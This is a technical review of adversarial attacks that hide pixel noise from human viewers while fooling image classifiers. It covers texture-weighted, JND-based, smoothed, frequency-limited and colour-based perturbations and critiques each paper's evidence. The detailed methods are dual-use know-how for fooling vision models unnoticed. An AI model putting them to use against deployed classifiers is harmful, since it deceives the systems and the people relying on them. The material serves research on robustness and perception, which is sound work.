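| Object | 93.6% | 3.8% | 12.9 |
| Everything else | 78.2% | 6.5% | 21.6 |
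| Whole image | 95.5% | 4.2% | 16.4 |

Noise on the object scored better largely because the attack needed less of it. The classifier relied more on the object, so changing fewer pixels there was enough to fool it. The better score therefore doesn't show that people are less sensitive to noise on objects. When the attack could change any part of the image, it often found the same or almost the same perturbation as when it was limited to the object.

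Confining noise to the object helped less when the attack still covered most of the object. Dai and colleagues restricted two existing attacks in this way. Both normally change nearly every pixel in the image, and each then changed about a third of the pixels. With 10,000 attempts allowed, MAD fell from 57.7 to 38.7 for one attack and from 53.0 to 45.4 for the other. Their own attack changed 3.4 per cent of the pixels and had a MAD of 12.6.

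Dai and colleagues counted noise as basically imperceptible if its MAD was 30 or less. They chose this cut-off by inspecting sample images from a different attack, so their success rates don't measure what viewers saw. Noise within this limit could still be obvious on some objects. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree, a 16-pixel block is about as wide as a stripe in Legge and Foley's grating, and a 13-level change across such a block would stand out on the side of a white van.

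*Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that noise is more effective on the object than in the background, but that a mask with an obvious boundary sometimes makes the noise more noticeable. Its method learns a map of how important each region is instead of cutting out the object. A dual-perturbation attack could have the same problem, because its limit jumps from 4 to 20 levels at the edge of the object.

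### Detecting noise and noticing it

The van and the hedge show how these designs differ from one another and from attacks that weight noise by local variance.

| Region | Example | Dual-perturbation attack | Saliency Attack | Variance-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth background | clear sky | strong noise | none | little |
| Textured background | hedge | strong noise | none | much |
| Smooth object | white van | weak noise | allowed | little |
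| Textured object | long-haired dog | weak noise | allowed | much |

People are less likely to notice noise in the hedge than on the van, because the hedge masks it better and draws less attention. The two effects conflict for the sky and the dog, because noise is easier to detect in the sky but people are more likely to look at the dog.

Whether the smoothness of an area or the attention it gets matters more depends on what the viewer is doing. As an invented example, suppose that people who look directly at the noise detect it 90 per cent of the time in the sky and 20 per cent of the time in the dog's fur, and that everyone looks at the dog. The sky is then the safer place to hide noise only if fewer than about 22 per cent of viewers look at it, because 0.9 × 0.22 is about 0.2. Somebody scrolling past the photograph might well ignore the sky, but an examiner searching for tampering will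 check it, which makes the dog much safer. Real percentages would have to come from testing viewers, with some told to look for noise and others given an unrelated task.

A viewer looking at the dog still sees the sky in peripheral vision, where people see fine patterns less well but can still detect coarse or strong ones. The attention argument is therefore more convincing for faint, fine grain than for the 20-level changes that Tong and colleagues used it to justify.

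## Attacks that put more noise where local variance is high

Other attacks set the amount of noise in each region by how much its pixel values vary, regardless of what the region shows. Several of them build on an earlier attack by Luo and colleagues, whose sensitivity weight greatly exaggerates how much noise texture can hide. Later designers changed this weight in several ways, but seldom to match measured thresholds.

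### How Luo and colleagues choose pixels

The attack is designed to make the classifier choose one particular wrong label, the target. It does this by increasing the difference between the target's probability and the highest probability of any other label. The classifier chooses the target once this difference is positive, and increasing it further makes the altered image more likely to still fool the classifier after compression or blurring.

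Each round has four steps.

1. For every pixel, the attack calculates the gradient of the gap, which is how fast the gap grows as the pixel's value rises.
2. It divides the gradient by the sensitivity weight, 1/SD, to get the pixel's priority. This is the same as multiplying the gradient by the local standard deviation.
3. It changes the pixels with the highest priorities by a small amount. In the experiments it changed 20 pixels per round by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 grey levels.
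4. It multiplies each pixel's total change by its weight and adds up the results. If this distance has reached a set limit, the attack stops.

The attack ranks the pixels as a shortcut because it can't try all of the roughly 17 trillion ways to pick 10 pixels out of 100.

Suppose that raising a pixel in the shuffled patch by one level widens the gap by 0.0001. Its priority is 0.0001 × 23.6, or about 0.0024. A pixel in the near-flat patch, where the standard deviation is 0.31, has a higher priority only if one level widens the gap by more than about 0.0075, which requires a gradient about 75 times as large.

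The same ratio applies to the distance. One step adds 0.11 to the distance in the shuffled patch and 8.1 in the near-flat patch. In some experiments, Luo and colleagues set the limit at 70 because they judged that smaller distances would not attract much attention. That limit allows nearly 650 steps on pixels like those in the shuffled patch, but only eight on pixels like those in the near-flat patch.

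The weight 1/SD is undefined on a perfectly flat patch. Treating it as infinite wouldn't harm the attack, which would never change those pixels, but it would make the distance useless for judging other attacks. Most of an MNIST image is black background, and changing a single pixel there would make the distance infinite. Luo and colleagues reported finite distances on MNIST even for the fast gradient sign method, which spreads noise over the whole image, so their program must handle flat windows in some way that the paper doesn't describe. If it uses a minimum standard deviation, lowering that minimum tenfold would make every change to a flat background count ten times as much.

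The paper also does not make clear whether the program recalculates the weights after each round. The published algorithm replaces the original image with the altered one at the end of each round. If it then measures the standard deviation again, the added noise makes smooth regions count as textured. Changing one pixel of a flat patch by one step raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.8 and lowers the weight from infinity to 1.25, so the algorithm would penalize later changes nearby much less.

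### The sensitivity weight against measured thresholds

The laws measured for gratings and for noise in photographs give ratios below 75. The next table applies each law to the same difference in standard deviation.

| Rule | How many times as much noise the shuffled patch hides as the near-flat patch |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity weight, 1/SD | 75 |
| White noise in photographs (slopes of 0.67 to 0.74) | 18 to 24 |
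| Gratings (exponent of 0.62) | 14.5 |
| Finest noise in photographs (slope of 0.46) | 7.3 |

For gratings, the weight exaggerates the difference about fivefold. The calculation extrapolates Legge and Foley's law to a patch with much less contrast than the law covers, but a more direct comparison gives nearly the same answer. On a typical screen, the patch's two levels, 100 and 150, have a luminance contrast of 42 per cent. For a grating mask of that contrast and the same frequency as the signal, Legge and Foley's formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 per cent, roughly 15 times the 0.3 per cent that their observers needed on a plain screen.

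The weight is too large for very smooth regions. As a region becomes smoother, 1/SD increases without limit, but the threshold stops falling at about 0.3 per cent, its value for a plain screen. A minimum standard deviation would correct this. Treating every value below about 1.6 grey levels as 1.6 would reduce the ratio in the example from 75 to about 15.

An attack based on too high an estimate of how much noise texture hides will put too much of its noise there. If texture hides only 15 times as much noise as a smooth area such as the sky, viewers may notice the noise in the texture when they would have missed a smaller amount in the sky.

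The distance's second weakness is that it simply adds up the weighted changes, so it can be low even when one spot is conspicuous. Changing one pixel by 50 levels adds as much to the distance as changing 50 equally textured pixels by one level each, though the single pixel may stand out as a speck. In Watson and Solomon's model, by contrast, the largest differences dominate the total, and Winkler and Süsstrunk's observers looked for the spot where noise was easiest to find.

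### What Luo and colleagues found

Luo and colleagues attacked the 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR10, chose target labels at random, and stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded. They mainly compared their method with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which finds the most influential pixels and pushes them to the maximum value.

| Attack | Distance on MNIST | Distance on CIFAR10 |
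|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 44.78 | 51.98 |
| JSMA | 80.34 | 92.25 |

Their attack tries to keep the distance low and JSMA ignores it, so this result was almost guaranteed. They argued that the distance reflects what people see because it agreed with a "human perception" comparison, which consisted of a figure with eight sample images and their own description of them. They reported no study with viewers. JSMA is also easy to beat on appearance, since any method that takes small steps will leave fewer glaring pixels.

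They also wrote incorrectly in their discussion that distances were larger on MNIST than on CIFAR10, and attributed this partly to MNIST's large uniform backgrounds. By their own figures, distances were smaller on MNIST for both attacks.

The paper has better evidence on robustness. Luo and colleagues limited every attack to a distance of 70 on CIFAR10, then added strong random noise to the altered images. The classifier still gave the target label for 62 per cent of the images altered by their own attack, compared with 33.2 per cent for JSMA and 21.5 per cent for the fast gradient sign method. Much of this advantage probably comes from widening the gap, which is unrelated to texture. But JSMA came second despite being the most visible, and Luo and colleagues suggested that a few large changes survive added noise better than many small ones. If so, putting large changes in textured pixels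 may make an attack more robust as well as harder to see.

### Sparse noise that avoids straight edges

An attack that changes very few pixels has to change each of them a lot, which usually makes them obvious. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, gave each pixel its own limit to prevent this. They measured the standard deviation of the pixel and its left and right neighbours, then did the same with the neighbours above and below, and took the square root of the smaller result:

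σ = √min(horizontal SD, vertical SD).

In a greyscale image, the attack may change the pixel by at most κσ, where κ is a constant for the whole attack. In a colour image, it multiplies the pixel's red, green and blue values by 1 + λσ, with λ between −κ and κ. All three share the same λ, so the pixel gets lighter or darker but approximately keeps its colour.

The next table applies the greyscale rule to the centre pixels of the three patches and of a diagonal edge, whose rows are 100 100 150, 100 150 150 and 150 150 150. The calculation scales pixel values to the range 0 to 1 and uses κ = 0.1 for illustration.

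| Patch | Horizontal SD | Vertical SD | σ | Largest change (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-flat | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.043 | 1.1 |
| Vertical edge | 0.092 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.304 | 7.8 |
| Diagonal edge | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.304 | 7.8 |

The rule distinguishes the vertical edge from the shuffled patch, which 1/SD can't do. It also allows the shuffled patch only about seven times as much noise as the near-flat one, close to what Winkler and Süsstrunk's slope for the finest noise implies. Croce and Hein used the square root for a different reason. They wanted to let the attack make larger changes where there is little variation, but still allow no change where there is none.

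How well the rule protects an edge depends on the edge's direction. Rotating the vertical edge by 45 degrees raises its noise limit from zero to that of the shuffled patch, even though a clean diagonal edge is just as regular. The rule therefore protects the edges of buildings and horizons better than those of faces or leaves.

To choose pixels, the attack first tries the largest allowed increase and decrease at each pixel and ranks these changes by their effect on the classifier's scores. It then tries random combinations that favour the highest-ranked changes, starting with two pixels and adding more until the label changes or the number of pixels reaches a maximum. The attack needs only the classifier's outputs, though Croce and Hein also built a version that uses gradients.

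In Croce and Hein's opening example, an unrestricted attack changed 0.04 per cent of the pixels, and the altered pixels were clearly visible. With the limits, the attack changed 2.7 per cent, and they judged the result imperceptible. The limits also made the attack less likely to succeed. The restricted attack worked on about 50 to 70 per cent of images against standard classifiers, which they described as lower than the rate for commonly used attacks.

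### Applying the variance map to any attack

Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022), in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images Using Perceptual Distance Minimization*, used Croce and Hein's σ as a multiplier instead of a limit. They divided the σ map by the square root of the sum of its squared values, then multiplied the noise from an existing attack by the result at each pixel.

At a fixed attack strength, weighting the noise toward high-variance areas greatly reduced the share of images that fooled the classifier. The scaling probably explains much of this drop. In a 299-by-299-pixel image, the scaled map has a root-mean-square value of 1/299, so it makes the noise far weaker overall as well as moving it into texture. Karli and colleagues therefore made the comparison fairer by raising the strength until the weighted attack fooled the classifier as often as the original.

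They scored visibility mainly with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares a neural network's responses to two images and was calibrated on human judgements. They also tested a second improvement, reducing the noise after the attack succeeds and stopping just before the classifier recovers the right label. The table gives results for one classifier, ResNet50, on photographs. The first attack is the fast gradient sign method at a 60 per cent fooling rate, and the second is its iterative form at 90 per cent. LPIPS values are multiplied by 100, and lower values mean less visible noise.

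| Version | LPIPS, single step | L2, single step | LPIPS, iterative | L2, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Weighted by σ | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Trimmed to reduce L2 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Weighted and trimmed | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

Moving noise into texture improved the images' LPIPS scores even though it increased the total noise. In the iterative attack, LPIPS fell by 22 per cent while L2 rose by 29 per cent, so judging the images by L2 alone would suggest that the weighting had made them worse.

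Trimming did about as well as weighting for the single-step attack and better for the iterative one. Much of the visible noise in these attacks was therefore unnecessary, wherever it was placed. Weighting also helped little with attacks that already keep their noise low. The Carlini and Wagner attack, for example, searches for the smallest L2 change. On a second classifier, Inception-V3, weighting this attack left LPIPS unchanged and raised L2 from 0.38 to 0.45.

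The method helped most in photographs with a smooth background such as sky, wall or sea. It did little for a picture of an umbrella that had hardly any smooth area to protect. It also did little for a flag against a very smooth background, where there was hardly any texture to hide noise in. The paper reports no study with viewers, so the evidence depends on how well LPIPS predicts what people notice.

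### Larger steps in pixels that vary more

*A Method to Generate Adversarial Examples Based on Color Variety* (Kamegawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2023) modifies JSMA by adjusting the size of each change. The method multiplies a standard step of 80 grey levels by the ratio of the variance in a 3 by 3 window to the variance in a larger window around it.

In a smooth area both variances are small, so their ratio can be large and the attack could make a big change in a clear sky. To avoid this, Kamegawa and colleagues divide by the variance of the whole image when the larger window's variance is below the median. In an image with a standard deviation of 50 levels, the step for the near-flat patch would then be only about 0.003 levels, which is rounded away when the image is stored in 8 bits.

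The attack was tested on 100 CIFAR10 pictures of ships, with "airplane" as the target class. Total change is the sum of all changes to pixel values, where 1 is the full range of a pixel value.

| Attack | Success rate | Pixels changed | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 83% | 32 | 18.55 |
| Earlier method with two fixed step sizes | 82% | 38 | 5.27 |
| Variance ratio | 82% | 47 | 4.75 |

With the variance ratio, the attack succeeded almost as often as JSMA but had to change about 45 per cent more pixels. Most of the reduction in total change had already come from the earlier method, which chose between a large and a small step. The finer adjustment removed only another 10 per cent. Total change also doesn't depend on where the noise falls, so it can't show whether the new placement makes the noise harder to see. Kamegawa and colleagues judged that by inspecting sample images themselves.

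### Noise shaped by JND maps

Two attacks from 2020 replaced the standard deviation with a JND map, which also accounts for brightness. They used it very differently.

In *AdvJND*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020) kept the map's pattern but discarded its thresholds. They squared each value to exaggerate the differences and rescaled the results so that the highest matched the full perturbation budget. Then they divided any value below half the budget by four. Suppose the JND model predicts a threshold of 9 grey levels for the most textured pixel in an image and 3 for a smooth pixel. Squaring raises the ratio between them from 3 to 9, and the division raises it to 36. With their budget of 0.2, or 51 levels, the textured pixel changes by 51 levels, far above its threshold of 9, and the smooth pixel changes by 1.4, well below its threshold of 3.

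The attack lowers the classifier's accuracy less than the unweighted versions do:

| Attack | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 | MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 83.4% | 97.8% |
| Single step | 12.9% | 9.0% | 43.6% |
| Single step with JND map | 29.5% | 9.2% | 58.5% |
| Iterative | 5.7% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Iterative with JND map | 16.6% | 7.5% | 2.4% |

Reducing noise in smooth areas makes the iterative attack only slightly less effective on the photographs in CIFAR10 and MiniImageNet. The iterative attack loses the most effectiveness on FashionMNIST, whose small greyscale pictures of clothing have plain backgrounds and little texture where noise can be added. On MiniImageNet, a single-step attack loses much more than the iterative one, perhaps because it has no later steps to make up for the reduced noise.

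Zhang, Qiao and colleagues also found that a JND-weighted image with a budget of 51 levels looked similar to an unweighted one with a budget of about 2.6. A budget is therefore a poor guide to how visible the noise is when an attack spreads the noise unevenly. However, they made this comparison by looking at sample images and reported no test with other viewers.

*Perception Improvement for Free* criticises Luo and colleagues and Croce and Hein for not explicitly modelling texture, edges and luminance. Its own attack limits the change at each pixel to a constant multiple of that pixel's JND threshold. For the single-step attack the constant was 2.2, so the noise was about twice the visible threshold estimated by the JND model. A smooth mid-grey area could change by about 6.6 levels, compared with 14 under the uniform budget. Textured areas could change by more.

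The researchers chose this constant so that the new attack and the uniform one had the same average success rate, 27.8 per cent, on six classifiers that the attack had not used. Ten volunteers compared altered images with the originals for two seconds and rated the quality of the altered ones from 1 to 5. The mean score rose from 1.79 for the uniform attack to 2.88 for the new one, where 2 means poor quality with disturbing artifacts and 3 means fair quality with acceptable distortion. Scores for two stronger attacks rose by about the same amount, from 2.12 to 3.17 and from 2.15 to 3.15.

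This is fairly direct evidence that placement matters. The attacks computed their noise in the same way and were about equally effective, so the main difference was how much each pixel could change. But the study was small, and viewers could still see the noise. The JND map also combines brightness with texture, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from texture alone. When the researchers instead matched the attacks on a computed image-quality score, the JND map raised the success rate by only 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points.

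### Texture combined with brightness and colour

Liu and colleagues' GreedyFool keeps Luo and colleagues' 1/SD weight but applies it to changes measured in JND steps. A change of 10 levels in a dark area near level 20 therefore counts about a quarter as much as the same change near level 127. GreedyFool also weights green by 0.587, red by 0.299 and blue by 0.114, so a blue change counts about a fifth as much as an equal green one.

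The attack doesn't need gradients. It starts with 200 random candidates, each giving a pixel's position and new colour, and improves them over 60 generations by combining promising ones. Each candidate's priority is the change it causes in the classifier's confidence divided by its perceptual loss, an estimate of how visible it is. The attack then adds the best candidates to the image until the label changes. It succeeded on all 1,000 images tested, but it had no limit on perceptual loss, so it could keep adding noise until it succeeded. The search took about 38 seconds for a CIFAR10 image and 95 seconds for a larger photograph.

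Sixty participants scored CIFAR10 images altered by GreedyFool, by Luo and colleagues' attack, and by the one-pixel attack, which changes a single pixel without regard to visibility. They had five seconds to rate each image from 0 (no difference from the original) to 10 (complete difference). GreedyFool had the lowest average score in all ten image classes.

That is much better evidence than a score on the attack's own metric, but it reveals little about the effect of texture. GreedyFool and the attack by Luo and colleagues use the same 1/SD weight, so that weight can't explain the difference between them. The one-pixel attack has no such weight, but it also ignores brightness and colour. The attacks also searched for pixels in different ways. Comparing GreedyFool with a version that lacked the texture term would have isolated that term's effect.

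### Choosing where to put a patch

An attacker who can alter only one block of an image has to choose the block's position as well as its contents. In IAP, Dutta and Zhang average Croce and Hein's σ over the three colour channels and use the result to calculate a sensitivity of 1/(σ + λ), where λ is a small constant. They use this sensitivity three times.

First, they slide a window of 84 by 84 pixels over the image to find a place for the patch. At each pixel, they divide the value from a class activation map by the sensitivity, then add up the results over the window. Suppose a smooth part of the object has an average map value of 0.8 and a σ of 0.05, and a textured part has an average map value of 0.3 and a σ of 0.25. If λ is negligible and both quantities are roughly constant within each window, the average scores are 0.04 for the smooth part and 0.075 for the textured part. The patch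 therefore goes in the textured part, even though the classifier relies more on the smooth part.

Second, they add a term to the attack's loss that penalises changes in sensitive areas. Third, they multiply each update by the pixel's current value and divide it by the sensitivity. They also average the gradient over red, green and blue, so all three change by the same fraction and the pixel keeps its basic colour.

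With "toaster" as the target, IAP succeeded on 99.1 to 99.6 per cent of photographs against four classifiers. An ordinary projected gradient descent attack, confined to a patch and limited to 16 grey levels, succeeded on 70.5 to 98.8 per cent. IAP was therefore no less successful on these images, but it needed a large patch, covering 14 per cent of the image. When Dutta and Zhang reduced the patch to 2 per cent, the success rate against one classifier fell from 99.4 to 72.2 per cent.

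They also showed pairs of clean and altered images to 28 people, all of whom had a background in machine learning and 82 per cent of whom were familiar with adversarial examples. The participants identified the altered image in 4.2 per cent of IAP pairs and 94.5 per cent of pairs from the projected gradient descent attack. The 4.2 per cent isn't comparable with a laboratory detection rate, because participants could answer that both images looked clean, which a forced-choice test doesn't allow.

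Dutta and Zhang attribute most of the patch's invisibility to the update rule. When they replaced the rule with Adam, a standard optimisation method, success rose slightly but the patch became much easier to see. Adam changes each colour channel separately and ignores the sensitivity map, so the replacement removed two features of the original rule. The original rule may make the patch less visible mainly by keeping each pixel's colour, by putting larger changes in texture, or by both. Testing it with the colour constraint but without the sensitivity map would help separate these effects.

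## Attacks that change the smoothness, frequency or colour of the noise

An attack can hide noise in texture only if the image has some. Other attacks leave noise in smooth areas but change its form to make it harder to see. Their designers disagree about which form is best. Some make the noise vary slowly across a smooth area such as a clear sky, some make it as fine as the pixels allow, and some restrict its colours.

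### Noise that copies the smoothness of the image

The four-step attack in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* modifies the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which treats each pixel separately and tends to produce fine-grained noise. The modified version's noise varies slowly where the image is smooth, stays rough where the image is textured, and can change abruptly at an edge.

1. It links each pixel to its nearest neighbours. A link's weight, w, is high if the two pixels have similar colours and near zero if their colours differ.
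2. It takes some rough noise, z, and computes a smoothed version, r.
3. It adds r to the image and measures how far the classifier is from making an error and how large r is.
4. It adjusts z to improve both measures, then smooths again.

The smoothed noise is the r that minimises

(α/2) Σ w(rᵢ − rⱼ)² + (1 − α) Σ (rᵢ − zᵢ)².

The first sum penalises differences between linked pixels, and the second keeps r close to z. For photographs α is 0.997, so the first sum dominates. (The full method also scales each pixel's noise by the total weight of its links.)

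This example uses two neighbouring pixels in isolation and leaves out the scaling. If the rough noise raises one pixel by 8 grey levels and lowers the other by 8, smoothing shrinks each change to about 0.01 levels in a clear sky, where the link weight is 1. Across a sharp boundary, where the weight is 0.001, each change is still nearly 5 levels. If the rough noise raises both pixels by 8, smoothing leaves both changes at 8. In the sky, smoothing therefore cancels out the grain and leaves only the changes that neighbouring pixels share.

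The noise can differ on the two sides of an edge, so it can strengthen or soften that edge. Rideaux and colleagues' results suggest that people notice strengthening more easily than softening, but the formula does not favour softening.

SmoothFool, an attack from 2020, smooths its noise everywhere, whatever the image contains. This is unnecessary in areas like a gravel path, where the texture could have hidden fine-grained noise. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* makes a similar criticism of earlier attacks with fixed filters. One of them needed three times the distortion to keep its success rate, and the paper suggests that it needed so much because the filter didn't adapt to the image.

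### Success rates and distortion

The smooth attack was tested on 1,000 photographs. A simpler method, also tested, smooths the gradient before each step of projected gradient descent under an L2 limit.

| Attack | Success, InceptionV3 | L2 distortion | Success, ResNetV2 | L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 99% | 4.91 | 99% | 9.84 |
| C&W with smoothing | 99% | 3.00 | 98% | 5.99 |
| Projected gradient descent | 100% | 1.80 | 100% | 3.63 |
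| Projected gradient descent with smoothing | 96% | 2.10 | 93% | 4.80 |

Smoothing reduced C&W's distortion by 39 per cent with almost no loss of success. The paper calls this surprising, because an extra constraint normally makes an attack need more distortion. A constraint cannot lower the smallest distortion that works, since the unconstrained attack could find the same smooth noise, so C&W must have stopped well short of its best result. Projected gradient descent succeeded slightly more often than unsmoothed C&W with little more than a third of the distortion, and the paper suggests that C&W's optimiser may be partly responsible. The smoothed attack's distortion was still about two-thirds larger than that of projected gradient descent.

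Visibility is harder to judge. By the MAD score, the smooth noise was less visible than C&W's in 93 per cent of the photographs, and in most of the others both scores were close to zero. Some of this advantage must come from the smooth noise's lower distortion. Lower distortion can't explain it in one illustrated photograph, where the smooth noise had a better MAD score than C&W's despite having more distortion (4.59 against 3.64). The 93 per cent figure doesn't cover projected gradient descent, so it can't show whether smooth noise is less visible than a smaller amount of grain.

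The smoothed attack also took longer, at 205 seconds per image compared with 47 for C&W. Smoothing lowered the success rate from 95 to 75 per cent against an InceptionV3 classifier trained to resist attacks.

The attack did worst on images made of flat stripes. For one such photograph, the preprint of *Smooth Adversarial Examples* gives a distortion of 10.32 with smoothing and 6.55 for C&W. The simpler method needed 31.76, more than eleven times as much as projected gradient descent without smoothing. According to the paper, flat stripes leave the attack few ways to vary its noise. In an image of 30 perfectly flat stripes, smooth noise could do little more than shift the red, green and blue of each stripe, so the attack would have about 90 numbers to adjust instead of one for every pixel value, and it would have to change each one much more.

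The preprint lists this photograph as an exception to its claim that the noise is totally invisible. The journal version claims only that the noise is less visible than C&W's, as measured by the MAD score. Both statements can be true, but they show that an image with plenty of smooth area can be the hardest case for an attack designed to protect smooth areas.

### What magnification can reveal

For their magnification test, which needs only the altered image, the designers computed at each pixel

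magnified value = (x − μ) / (0.8σ + 0.2σ_image),

where x is the pixel's value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation around it, and σ_image is the standard deviation of the whole image. Suppose σ_image is 50 levels. The denominator is 10.8 in a sky with a local standard deviation of 1, and 42 in gravel with a local standard deviation of 40. The formula therefore amplifies a one-level deviation almost four times as much in the sky as in the gravel.

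In the published example, the magnified image shows the noise from C&W and four other attacks, while the smooth attack's image looks like the magnified original. This gives the smooth attack an advantage against an examiner who uses this tool, but the test favours smooth noise. Noise that varies slowly across the image raises the local mean μ almost as much as it raises the pixel, so subtracting μ removes most of it. The filter that computes μ has a width setting of 5. If that means a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the subtraction keeps nearly all of a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels, about 42 per cent of one that repeats every 30, and less than 1 per cent of one that repeats every 300. An examiner could still see a broad, faint blotch in the unmagnified image even though the tool removes it.

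### Noise confined to fine detail

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*. (This is a different group from the Luo and colleagues who proposed the sensitivity weight.) They also criticised C&W's noise as easy to perceive on a smooth background. Their picture shows the noise multiplied by 25, so it is better evidence of where the noise falls than of whether people can see it.

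Their attack, SSAH, has two parts. The first pushes the classifier's internal representation of the image away from the original's and towards that of the most dissimilar image in the same batch. The second penalises low-frequency changes, using a Haar wavelet transform to split each image into a coarse version and three sets of fine detail. Rebuilding the image from the coarse version alone replaces every 2-by-2 block of pixels with its average. The penalty is the total difference between the rebuilt original and the rebuilt altered image.

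Adding 8 levels to all four pixels of a block gives a penalty of 32, while adding 8 to two of them and subtracting 8 from the other two gives no penalty because the block's average stays the same.

SSAH's designers justify the penalty by arguing that people are more sensitive to smooth regions than to edges and complex textures. But the penalty depends only on the noise. Averaging is linear, so subtracting the averaged original from the averaged attacked image cancels the image and leaves only the averaged noise. A checkerboard of plus and minus 8 levels averages to zero, so it incurs no penalty in either gravel or a clear sky. SSAH's noise does gather on edges and textures in the published pictures, but the formula doesn't require this. Edges also may not hide noise well, since the JND research found that people notice changes there more easily than in texture.

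The table compares four attacks, each of which succeeded on 98 to 99 per cent of the photographs. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much the altered images differ from the originals in the features of the InceptionV3 network. Lower values are better in every column.

| Attack | Largest change (grey levels) | L2 | Low-frequency change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 10 | 1.51 | 0.67 | 12.14 |
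| PerC-AL | 31 | 4.35 | 1.59 | 11.56 |
| SSAH without the penalty | 3 | 2.34 | 1.05 | 4.63 |
| SSAH | 3 | 1.81 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

The penalty almost eliminated low-frequency change but improved FID by only 0.73. Changing the attack's objective accounts for the other 7.5 points of SSAH's lead over C&W. Even the 0.73 may not be due to frequency alone, because total noise fell at the same time. Luo, Lin and colleagues say FID generally agrees with human judgement, but it is an awkward measure here because it relies on a neural network's features, and adversarial noise is designed to disturb such features. A high score could mean that the noise partly fooled the scoring network.

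### How viewing distance changes what people see

Whether slow or fine noise is harder to see in a smooth region depends on each one's frequency at the eye, as the contrast sensitivity function describes. The next table gives that frequency, in cycles per degree, for three patterns on a screen with 60 pixels per degree at the normal viewing distance.

| Pattern repeats every | At half the distance | At the normal distance | At twice the distance |
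|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 30 pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 600 pixels | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

People are most sensitive to frequencies like those in the middle row. SSAH shifts noise towards the frequencies in the top row, where it is hard to see from a normal distance and invisible from further away. The noise largely loses this concealment on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the other two datasets in the SSAH tests, because viewers normally enlarge them.

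Slow noise has the reverse problem. Stepping back, or viewing a thumbnail, moves a broad gradient towards the frequencies people see best.

Smoothing the noise in a sky could make it more visible if the pixel grain became 30-pixel waves of the same strength. On a plain grey area at level 128, Legge and Foley's threshold of 0.3 per cent at 2 cycles per degree corresponds to waves of about 0.17 grey levels. Smooth noise is invisible there only if it is extremely weak or its waves are much broader.

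Saving an image in an 8-bit format rounds away a smooth wave weaker than half a brightness level. A wave of one level survives as flat bands separated by one-level steps, which could show up as faint contour lines across a clear sky. Adding fine random grain would break up these lines, but the smoothing was meant to remove that grain.

*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested noise in separate frequency bands, limited by just-noticeable-difference (JND) thresholds. In its example photograph, low-frequency noise caused colour artefacts on the ground, while middle- and high-frequency noise produced texture patterns that were harder to perceive. The paper concludes that people are more sensitive to low-frequency differences even under these limits. One example can't establish that, but it shows that noise can be visible even without fine grain.

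### Which frequencies fool the model

Low-frequency and high-frequency noise work almost equally well against some models, so an attacker could choose the band that people see least. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models on 400 samples with a budget of 8/255. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 79 per cent when limited to low frequencies and 82 per cent when limited to high ones.

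Adversarially trained models give attackers less choice over the frequency of the noise. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that attacks on one such model changed mainly low frequencies. SSAH also had little effect on a classifier trained with TRADES, a strong defence, lowering its accuracy on CIFAR10 only from about 85 per cent to about 79 per cent. C&W, which has no frequency penalty, did slightly worse, so the penalty isn't the main reason for SSAH's weak result.

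Compression also removes fine noise. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes noise that people can add to their photographs to stop others from using them to generate deepfakes. It reports that JPEG compression at a quality setting of 50 preserves at least 95 per cent of low-frequency energy but only 56.5 per cent of high-frequency energy, so the method moves the noise into low and middle frequencies. If a website compresses uploads, an attacker may have to use more visible noise.

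### Changing colour instead of brightness

PerC-AL, which Zhao, Liu and Larson proposed in 2020, replaces the Lp norm with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look. This lets the attack change pixel values a lot if the colours still look similar. In the SSAH tests, its largest change averaged about 31 grey levels, three times C&W's, yet its total colour difference was 91, compared with 153 for C&W and 124 for SSAH. The formula compares each pixel only with its own original colour, so a given shift counts the same in a smooth area as in a textured area of the same colour. It also counts the same whether the changed pixels are isolated or form a broad patch.

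The attack in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) combined the idea that people are more sensitive to low frequencies with the idea that they are more sensitive to changes in brightness than in colour.

They illustrated the first idea with equal noise in a sky and on rocks. This is really an example of masking, since only the background differs, so their attack measures the image rather than the noise. It compares each pixel with the average of its neighbours above and below and with the average of those to the left and right, and uses the smaller difference. If this is below 0.01 of the full range, or about 2.6 levels, the attack leaves the pixel unchanged. It therefore leaves the centre of the near-flat patch, which differs by 1 level, and the centre of the vertical edge, which matches the pixels above and below. It may change the centre of the shuffled patch,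 which differs by 25 levels in both directions.

Ho and Wookey first tried to keep brightness constant and change only colour, but this failed. One version rarely fooled the classifier, and another covered the image in coloured speckle that was easier to see than the noise from an ordinary attack. They then did the opposite and changed only pixels whose red, green and blue gradients had the same sign, so that the noise mostly made pixels lighter or darker. They reasoned that such noise stays within the image's existing palette.

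Image size may explain the failure. The evidence cited for the second idea was colour television and video formats that store colour at reduced resolution. These formats work because people miss fine colour detail. The test images were only 32 pixels wide, so their coloured pixels were no longer fine once the images were enlarged.

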